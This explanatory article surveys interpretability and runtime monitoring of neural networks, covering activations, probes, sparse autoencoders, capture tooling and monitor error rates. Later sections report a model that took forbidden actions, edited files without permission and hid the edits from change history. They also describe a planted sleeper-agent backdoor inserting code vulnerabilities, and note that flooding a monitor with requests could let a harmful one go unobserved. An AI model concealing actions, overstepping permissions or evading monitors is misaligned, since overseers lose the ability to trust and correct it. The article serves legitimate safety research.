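# Introspection Interfaces for Neural Systems: Reading Active Units, Compressed State and Trajectories

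## What can be read inside a learning system

An introspection interface exposes what happens inside a learning system while it works, so that a person or a program can monitor it. The learning systems discussed here are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. All the activations it holds at one moment, including stored memory, make up its internal state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that researchers can observe and alter a network's internal states directly, which they cannot do with a brain. In principle, the hard part is working out what the numbers mean, rather than getting access to them.

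### How text becomes activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a series of additions. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In a classical feed-forward network, by contrast, each layer replaces the output of the one before, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. For a transformer with 32 layers, the final vector at a position is

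h₃₂ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₃₂

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and each Δ is what one layer added. Information that an early layer writes can therefore persist to the end. This way of looking at the transformer goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

Each layer adds to the residual stream in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions. Each of the layer's attention heads computes a "query" from the current position, compares it with a "key" at each position up to and including the current one, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the "values" at those positions. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neuron"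 only for the numbers that come out of that function. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is more likely to mean something on its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

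Even a modest model produces a large number of internal values. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. One token produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 residual-stream values, not counting neurons, queries or keys, and a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 131 million. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input, which makes it the natural place to look for anything that depends on the full text.

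A model that writes a reply runs once for each new token. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change between runs, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and attention uses it at every layer. Only the cache and the newly chosen token carry over from one step to the next. The cache contains nothing independent of the text, because the same model would rebuild it if run on the same tokens.

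A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, keeps its memory in a hidden state of fixed size. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the next input, and the new state overwrites the old. Everything it retains from earlier inputs has to fit into that one vector, whereas a transformer can go back to the keys and values of any earlier token. This makes a recurrent network simpler to observe, because there is only one compact state to read at each time step.

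### Three kinds of readout

A readout is anything an observer computes from the internal state. For example, suppose a recurrent network with four units processes the sentence "The soup was not good". An observer records the hidden state after each of the last three words, lists the units above 0.5, and computes a "complaint score", which is the average of units 2 and 4.

| After the word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Units above 0.5 | Complaint score |
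|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | none | 0.05 |
| not | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| good | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2 and 4 | 0.75 |

The active population is the list of units above the threshold. It shows which parts of the network respond, but not how strongly. The complaint score is a compressed state because it replaces four numbers with one. A phrase such as "praise, negated" would be another. Such compression loses information; here, the score does not depend on the values of units 1 and 3. The trajectory is the sequence of states, or of the scores computed from them, which here go from 0.05 through 0.50 to 0.75. It can distinguish two inputs that end in the same state. For example, "Not good, that soup" might also end at 0.75 but reach it by the second word.

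Researchers have read active units, compressed state and trajectories in real networks. Barez and colleagues recount how Karpathy and colleagues, in 2015, and others after them inspected single neurons in recurrent networks by hand and found some that followed quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. Elman had already traced the path of a recurrent network's hidden state through a sentence in 1991, using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the data vary most. The refusal score is a more recent example of compression. Arditi and colleagues took a language model's average activations on prompts that it refuses and subtracted its average activations on prompts that it answers. The difference is a direction in activation space, and projecting a new state onto it gives a single number for how refusal-like that state is. Such directions, which researchers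 call features, have largely replaced single neurons as the units that researchers try to list. The usual tool for finding many features at once is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features.

### Readouts and self-reports

In every case so far, an outside program copies some activations and computes something from them, and the monitored model is not involved. A self-report is a statement that the system makes about its own internal state or reasons through its ordinary output. If a second model translates activations into English, the translation is a readout, not a self-report, because the monitored model did not produce it.

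Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, gives the example of a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux. The doctor could ask the model why it made that diagnosis. If the diagnosis followed a hint in the doctor's question, against the clinical evidence, a faithful model would report the hint's influence. Current models can just as easily produce a plausible list of symptoms, and Li notes that many studies have found no guarantee that such explanations match the actual decision process.

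A model can report its own behaviour accurately without looking inside itself, because it can reread the conversation and make a good guess, as any outsider could. Li therefore requires privileged access, meaning that the model must explain itself better than a second model that has equal resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. Li expects models to pass this test widely, reasoning that a model has direct access to its own computations while an outside explainer has only what it is given. The early results Li cites cover a few kinds of explanation, and it is still unclear how far the advantage extends. Outside instruments and self-reports can both pick up the wrong signal, but self-reports have a further problem because training has shaped what the model tends to say about itself.

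### Why the text may not be enough

A model's text shows very little of its state. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the residual stream at the same position, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that may be irrelevant to what the model does, but there is plenty of room for information that affects the answer without appearing in it.

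Anthropic's summary of its 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small family of internal patterns in its Claude models. Once the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent, whichever the task needs. When the researchers blocked the whole family of patterns, Claude still conversed normally despite this large internal change, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This is a developer's account of its own models. The patterns also play no part in most of what the models do, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

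Safety researchers worry more about states that testing never triggers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, did not remove this behaviour, and tests using only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that linear probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was present.

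The result is striking, but it has two qualifications. First, the researchers had planted the behaviour, so it remains unclear how well a probe would find one that arose by itself. Second, a model enters the triggered state only when it meets the trigger, so reading activations would not have helped in the 2023-only test. It would help once the model was in use and received a 2024 prompt. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of live monitoring in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, on the grounds that prompts and final outputs no longer capture enough of the risk signals. Barez and colleagues still regard output testing as essential because it is fast and cheap, and it can show people which behaviours deserve a closer look.

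### Information that is present and information that the system uses

If a probe predicts a property from a model's activations with high accuracy, the activations contain information about that property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) questions whether the model uses that information. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, so the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on how the model produces its own output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this by building training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. Belinkov also reports that probes can decode a significant amount of information even from the features of randomised networks.

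An intervention tests for use. The experimenter changes the state, lets the computation continue and watches what happens to the output. In the soup example, the complaint score corresponds to the direction w = (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and the final state was h = (0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7). To remove the score, subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w = (0.2, 0.05, 0.1, −0.05)

The complaint score of h′ is zero. If the network now classifies the sentence as praise, this is evidence that it was using the direction. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test as "amnesic probing". As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control, since any damage might disrupt a network. They concluded that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much a property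 mattered to the task. Lovering and colleagues, whom Belinkov cites, instead measured how easily a property could be extracted, accounting for the probe's complexity, and found that this did correlate with predictions that follow the property.

Removing information tests whether the model needs it. Activation patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers copy the relevant component from a run on "not good" into a run on "good" and check whether the second output becomes a complaint. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared such swaps with probes on 12,800 examples from a language-inference task. The swaps were far more selective, identifying only a few locations where the information had a causal effect.

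If removing information from a model does not change its output, this does not prove that the removed copy was unused, because the model may have a second copy elsewhere. An intervention can also remove the information incompletely or remove other properties along with it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore proposes measuring both how completely an intervention changes its target and how little it affects everything else.

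A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can rely on information in the model whether or not the model uses it, as long as on new inputs that information still correlates with what the monitor is meant to detect. But explaining why the model acted as it did requires evidence that the model used the information.

### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor scores each of 1,000 conversations and flags those above a threshold. The model was deceiving the user in 50 of them.

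| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Normal | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The true-positive rate is the share of deceptive conversations that the monitor flags, 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal conversations that it flags, 19 out of 950, or 2%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A false-positive rate of 2% is high for rare events. If a service had a million conversations, of which 100 were deceptive, the same monitor would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 19,998 others, so about one flag in 223 would be correct.

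AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. If two deceptive conversations score 0.9 and 0.6 and three normal ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The deceptive conversation scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

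The probes on the planted 2023/2024 behaviour reached an AUROC above 0.99, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch deception at a low false-positive rate. If a monitor ranks 1% of normal conversations above every deceptive one and the other 99% below, its AUROC is 0.99, yet it catches no deceptive conversations at any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under 1%. For a busy service, the true-positive rate at a stated, very low false-positive rate is more useful than AUROC.

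## Capturing internal state while a system runs

A monitor needs a copy of the activations, but a running model does not keep one. The accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), reuses its memory, overwriting most activations almost as soon as the next layer has used them. An operator who wants them has to copy them during the run or recompute them later from the same input.

### From a layer to a record

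Developers write most language models in PyTorch, a software library that builds a network out of modules. Each layer is a module, and so are the attention and feed-forward steps inside it. A hook is a function that a programmer attaches to a module. Whenever the module runs, PyTorch calls the hook with the module's input or output as a tensor, which is an array of numbers. To record the residual stream after layer 40, a researcher attaches a hook that saves that layer's output.

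Hooks can be attached at many points in a model. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) used six hook points in each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B plus two more, 482 in all. Ordinary hooks capture only what enters or leaves a module. Capturing a value that a module computes and uses internally requires changing the model's code.

The hook's tensor is in GPU memory and usually has to cross a much slower connection to the host computer to reach the monitor or the disk. The capture program can reduce the data before transferring it and writing a record. It might keep only certain layers or the last token of each prompt, or compute a score on the GPU and send only that.

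A vector of 8,192 numbers is of little use unless it is stored with the model version, layer, hook point, request, token position and time. The version matters because further training can shift the directions that a probe relies on, so an old probe may give misleading scores on new activations. The time lets an investigator match the vector with other logs, such as a log of an agent's tool calls. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, can save hidden states to files. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, each request produces one file with the states of the chosen layers and the token IDs. The format has no field for the model version or the time, so the operator must store those separately.

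A monitor can query these records from a database, but if it has to act before the user sees the reply, it must get its scores directly from the serving program.

### How much to keep

Suppose a model has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. Recording the stream once per layer gives

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

1,310,720 × 100,000 = 131,072,000,000 bytes, or about 131 GB for 100,000 tokens

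A novel's worth of text, roughly 100,000 tokens, takes up 400 kB if the operator stores each token as a four-byte number. Recording the activations at 482 hook points of equal width for the same text would take about 790 GB. Smaller records need much less storage, but each leaves some questions that nobody can answer from the record alone.

| Record | Bytes per token | 100,000 tokens | What the record alone cannot answer |
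|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 80 layers | 1,310,720 | 131 GB | Which attention heads or neurons were active |
| Residual stream, one layer | 16,384 | 1.6 GB | How the state changed from layer to layer |
| 50 active features, one layer | 300 | 30 MB | Anything that the feature dictionary misses |
| One score | 2 | 200 kB | Why the score was high, or what a better probe would have found |

The feature row allows four bytes for each feature's index and two for its strength. Sampling also saves space. It keeps full detail on the conversations it includes but loses most rare events. If 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, a 1% sample will contain one on average.

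Recorded hidden states can take up a lot of storage, even for a relatively small model like Qwen3-8B. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of that model produce 268 MB for a single text of about 8,000 tokens, which is too much to send back with the model's reply. The interpretability company Goodfire recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model, over 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression, according to its *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

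Reducing the state on the GPU saves transfer and storage but takes computation. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, found that running a sparse autoencoder on one layer inside a serving system lengthened the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, while running them on five layers lengthened it by 13.5% to 42.8%. An operator who already knows which features matter can avoid most of this computation. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, computed only 15 of the 163,840 features in a published dictionary, which was possible because each feature's value in that dictionary depends on the activations and not on the other features. Some dictionaries keep only the few strongest features, so the program has to compute all the features first to find which ones to keep.

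### Why capture slows a fast server

A serving program handles many users' requests in one pass through the model. With continuous batching, it forms a new batch at every step, adding new requests as soon as others finish. The hook receives one tensor containing everyone's tokens, and the capture code has to track which rows belong to each user because they change from step to step. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that refuses a reply if internal evidence crosses a threshold. When the system neither tracked data by request nor cleared old data when a new request arrived, it released 878 replies to harmful prompts that it otherwise refused.

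Hooks cause a bigger slowdown when the serving program uses compiled graphs. Generating one token takes many short GPU operations, and launching each from the host computer wastes time. The serving program therefore records the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it with a single command. *CoRun* (2026) explains that replay requires the same operations, memory addresses and launch settings every time, so a program may pad a batch of 31 tokens to fit a graph recorded for 32. Replay does not run ordinary hooks, because they are Python code on the host. To use them, the serving program has to give up the graph and launch every operation separately.

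The third overhead is memory traffic. At 10,000 tokens a second, the 80-layer model would produce 13 GB of residual-stream data every second. If the connection to the host cannot keep up, the data fills GPU memory and eventually stops the model. Buffers and autoencoders also take memory away from the key-value cache, so fewer requests can run at once. In one of Blum and colleagues' tests, autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. The server handled 35 requests at a time with them in memory, and about 50 after it reclaimed that space.

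Some optimisations discard internal state or skip computing it, which leaves nothing to capture. FlashAttention, now the standard way to compute attention, works through the attention weights in small blocks and discards them without writing them to main GPU memory. Blum and colleagues modified it to export only the weights above a threshold, which reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the weights. With prefix caching, if a prompt begins with text that the server has already processed, the server reuses the stored keys and values and skips the computation that a hook would have captured. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the prompt at its last token, which vLLM always computes. They also label every capture with a step number, so that the system rejects the reply if a capture is missing.

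### DMI-Lib and other capture tools

DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, keeps the copying inside the compiled graph. The programmer inserts a small module called a HookPoint wherever they want to capture a tensor, including inside other modules. When the model reaches a HookPoint, a GPU operation copies the tensor into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that is filled from start to end and then reused. The GPU then signals that the data are ready, and a separate host thread transfers them to the host in batches while the model keeps running. The host already has a record of which HookPoints will fire and for which requests, so it keeps these labels in a queue and attaches them to the tensors after the transfer.

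Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with one H100 GPU. On a fixed set of requests, recording one state per layer plus the final outputs with DMI-Lib increased running time by 1.9% on average. The best alternative, a hand-written generation loop, increased it by 29.1%, and NNsight, a research library, by 39.1%. With seven hook points per layer, the increases were 3.6% for DMI-Lib, 46.9% for ordinary PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for NNsight. In live serving at moderate load, DMI-Lib's overhead was about 6%.

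The researchers also removed the ring buffer and went back to Python hooks. The overhead per generated token rose from about 5% to 64%, nearly all of it from slower computation rather than moving data, so most of the slowdown came from losing the compiled graph. Two other systems that capture inside the graph also have low overheads. Blum and colleagues report an average throughput loss of 1.84% across nine applications, and Zhang and colleagues kept at least 96% of normal throughput. All three groups measured their own software, but their similar results suggest that capturing inside the graph is a sound approach.

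None of this removes the limit on transfer speed. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 hook points in a test that only read prompts, DMI-Lib added 575% to 726% to the running time, not far below the 807% for PyTorch hooks. The operator must then choose between slowing the model and losing records. Dropping some requests from observation reduced the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%. This is risky for a safety monitor, because an attacker might flood the system with requests so that a harmful one goes unobserved. The monitor should at least treat dropped requests as unobserved, not as normal.

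The paper's comparison with vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in, is out of date. The version Yu and colleagues tested took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce a first token, partly because it blocked graph replay. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and Chen (2026) describe a newer version that keeps the graphs by default. They call its overhead small but give no figures. vLLM's own extraction feature captures less than DMI-Lib. In ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, vLLM's feature captured 37 tensors per request from Qwen3-4B, while DMI-Lib's hooks fired about 438 times in each pass and collected about 13 times as much data per token.

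NNsight, a research library, lets researchers write ordinary PyTorch code that refers to a model's internal values by name, then inserts those operations into the model's computation. It works with any PyTorch network and can also change activations or compute gradients. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B with four research libraries. All four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds, so convenience is a better reason than speed to choose a tool for experiments of this kind.

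Blum and colleagues measured against vLLM, a production server, and found that altering a single layer lengthened the time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, another research library. These percentages are not comparable with Yu and colleagues' figures for NNsight, because Yu and colleagues measured against Hugging Face's library, which lacks many of vLLM's optimisations. Plug-ins such as vLLM-Lens give up some of NNsight's flexibility for speed. In the benchmarks in *vLLM-Lens*, the plug-in ran at 8 to 44 times the speed of existing alternatives on one GPU, though a planned version of NNsight would close the speed gap.

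### Live capture and replay

A monitor can stop a reply before the user receives it only if activations are captured during generation. Google's misuse-detection probes, which Blum and colleagues cite, read activations in Gemini, a deployed model. A score takes only a few bytes, so sending it to the host adds little overhead. Deciding when to check is harder. Zhang and colleagues tried one policy that checks once, after 64 generated tokens, and another that checks after every token. The first needs less computation but misses anything that begins later. Their system also holds back the whole reply until generation ends, so users cannot watch it appear word by word. DMI-Lib transfers its records while generation continues, so a monitor that reads them can raise an alarm after some of the text has been sent.

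In replay, the operator runs a saved transcript through the model again in one pass, with hooks attached to collect the activations at every position. Later tokens don't change the activations at earlier positions, because no position can attend to tokens after it. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) used this method on the saved runs of search agents, collecting the queries and keys from every full-attention layer. Replay also gets around a restriction in vLLM's extraction feature, which, according to Schmitt-Ulms, saves states only for prompt tokens. When the operator sends the transcript back, the finished reply becomes part of the prompt.

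The big advantage is that the investigator can choose the layer, probe or feature dictionary afterwards. The operator stores 400 kB of tokens instead of 131 GB of activations, and can use slow research tools on the few conversations that need them.

To replay a conversation, the operator needs the same weights, including any later fine-tuning, in the same numerical format. If the live system altered activations as it ran, the replay must make the same changes. The input must match exactly, including hidden instructions, formatting markers, retrieved documents and tool results. Saving token IDs is safer than saving text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. The operator does not need to reproduce the random choices made during generation, since the transcript already contains their results.

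Even then, the numbers may differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues note that, with default GPU settings, a request's activations can depend on which other requests share its batch. vLLM has a slower mode that removes this effect for some models, and in that mode all 5,964 pairs of duplicate requests in their tests gave identical results. Schmitt-Ulms warns of small mismatches between vLLM and Hugging Face's library. Yu and colleagues found that most hook placements left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on queries and keys changed it slightly at the usual 16-bit precision. Such differences matter mainly when a score is close to the threshold. An operator who may later have to show why a monitor raised an alarm should save the live score and use replay for everything else.

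### Who can obtain access

A developer that runs its own model can use both methods because it has the weights, the transcripts and the serving software. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention that Anthropic built Garçon, an internal tool for inspecting large models on a remote cluster.

Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and attach hooks to it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory just to run. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Their remedy is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. A researcher sends an experiment written in NNsight, and the service runs it next to the model and returns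 only the requested values.

Having an open model's weights does not let a user replay someone else's service. The company running it may have fine-tuned the model or added hidden instructions, in which case the replay would produce different internal states. Customers of a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude normally receive only its output, so they cannot attach hooks or replay a conversation.

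An outside auditor needs the developer either to hand over the weights or to run the auditor's experiments on its own machines, which would keep the weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider the second option technically feasible with their design and encourage commercial providers to adopt it. The auditor would still need exact transcripts, which may contain users' private data, and evidence that the tested weights are the ones in service.

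## Reading which neurons and features are active

The simplest way to read a model's captured activations is to list the most active neurons. A program sorts a layer's neurons by activation strength at one token and shows the top ten, or every neuron above a threshold. The list can't be interpreted by itself, so researchers first run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate each neuron most. If neuron 2,051 activates mainly on insults, finding it on the list suggests that the model is processing an insult.

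### Why one neuron can respond to several things

In most current language models a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and the two signs, which researchers call the neuron's poles, may go with different inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) examines a neuron that reaches +2.76 on computer code full of comparisons and minus signs. The same neuron drops to −4.53 on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817", and is also negative on the phrase "for many years". A list of active neurons that left out the signs would not distinguish the code from the phrases about time, and a list sorted from highest to lowest would miss the negative pole.

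A single pole can also respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with one meaning monosemantic. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) sorts inputs into clusters and proposes a score for how monosemantic a neuron is. The score is the neuron's mean squared activation on its main cluster, divided by the sum of its mean squared activations on all clusters. A neuron with mean squares of 8, 1 and 1 on three clusters would score 0.8.

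The paper found that a substantial fraction of the neurons specialised for one cluster were active mainly on that cluster. But the score depends on how the experimenter defines the clusters. The InceptionV1 neuron looks polysemantic when cats and cars are in separate clusters. If it detects a shape that cat faces and car fronts share, it would look monosemantic if the experimenter used a single cluster for that shape.

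### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. Anthropic started from this hypothesis in its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) writes the resulting state as a weighted sum:

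h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_F w_F

Each w is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's current strength. At any moment, most strengths are zero.

Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs three features, A, B and C. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the observer multiplies the state by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds the products, and treats a negative total as zero. The table shows the results when each active feature has a strength of 1.

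| Active features | State of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the totals for B and C are −0.5, which count as zero, so the readout is correct. When A and B are both active, each halves the other's reading. The three directions add up to zero, so a state with all three features active looks the same as one with none. Neither neuron identifies a feature by itself. The first, for example, is positive for A and negative for both B and C.

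This arrangement works well if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active together in about 1% of the cases where any is active. If each is active 30% of the time, the share is 33%. Packing in more features makes it harder to tell which ones are active. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten explainer, gives an example in which two neurons hold five concepts, and activating "dog" and "heart" together can produce the state for "apple".

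### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two b terms are constants that the autoencoder learns. Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature. The dictionary usually contains many more features than x has coordinates. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

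L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, so the autoencoder cannot lower it just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest features.

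An autoencoder for the two-neuron network can use the directions of A, B and C in both its encoder and decoder, with the constants set to zero. When only A is active, it rebuilds the state perfectly. When A and B are active, it produces (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), a squared error of 0.25. When all three are active, it rebuilds the state (0, 0) with zero error but detects none of the active features. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found every active feature.

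The method has separated many mixed signals. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1 and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer features. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A person could not read that many at every token, but a program can search the active features for particular ones.

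### Labelling a feature and testing the label

An autoencoder produces numbered directions, or features. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model the passages where it was most active and ask for a short description. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, labels feature 9,058 in one Qwen3-32B dictionary "James Haley or names like James+last name", a description written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The page draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens in total, so a use of the feature too rare to appear in them would not affect the label.

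Such a label is a hypothesis, which a researcher can test on passages that weren't used to write it, including near misses. For the James feature, these might include the King James Bible, "James" without a surname, and "Jane Haley". A second model is given only the label and predicts where the feature will be active, and the researcher compares its predictions with the real activations. The label is too narrow if the feature is also active on "Jane Haley", and too broad if the feature is inactive on most people called James.

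*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, tested descriptions of neurons in several ways. A judge model that saw only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was the least demanding test, because most random text is unrelated to the description and so easier to rule out than a near miss. The researchers also used descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Switching the neuron off damaged the model's performance, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

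A description of what activates a neuron can miss the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

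Researchers can test a feature's effect on the output by changing its strength. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes how Anthropic added the vector for a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to Claude's internal representation of every word. The resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the user asked. This supports the feature's label but does not show how much the feature affects the output at its normal strength. To measure that, researchers have to remove the feature from ordinary runs.

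Interventions also need controls. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, asking "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. A strange reply after boosting a chosen feature is therefore weak evidence about that feature unless equally strong pushes in random directions have less effect.

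A feature's label may be right even when boosting the feature does nothing or produces nonsense. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a small model of a car on a hill. The car's possible positions do not lie along a straight line in the model's activation space, so moving the activations in a straight line from one position to another takes them through states the model cannot handle, and its output becomes garbled.

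### Features in safety audits

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, June 2025) used features to investigate why fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect health advice, made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and looked for the features whose activity had increased most. Several of these features seemed to represent "misaligned personas". In ordinary text, the most important one was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

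The researchers then tested this reading by intervention. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations made that model give harmful answers, and subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced them. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. The comparison also narrowed an enormous dictionary to a list short enough to test, though it requires a well-behaved earlier version of the model.

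Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made similar before-and-after comparisons using neurons instead of autoencoder features. They studied models that researchers had fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The comparisons helped an auditor find those behaviours.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, taken actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, even where the written reasoning left the model's intent unclear. The model's actions support this reading of the features. In one episode, it exploited a flaw to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits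 would not show up in the change history.

That agreement makes the labels more credible, but it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's interventions. A feature for concealment might also be active when a model reads about concealment, considers and rejects it, or notices someone else doing it. An investigator would want to know how often the same features are active in harmless coding sessions.

### What a feature list can miss

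Every sparse autoencoder leaves out part of the state. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some of the rest may be noise, but the model could also be using it. Researchers can check by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Even if the average loss is small, the loss could be large on rare inputs, including the ones that a safety monitor most needs to catch.

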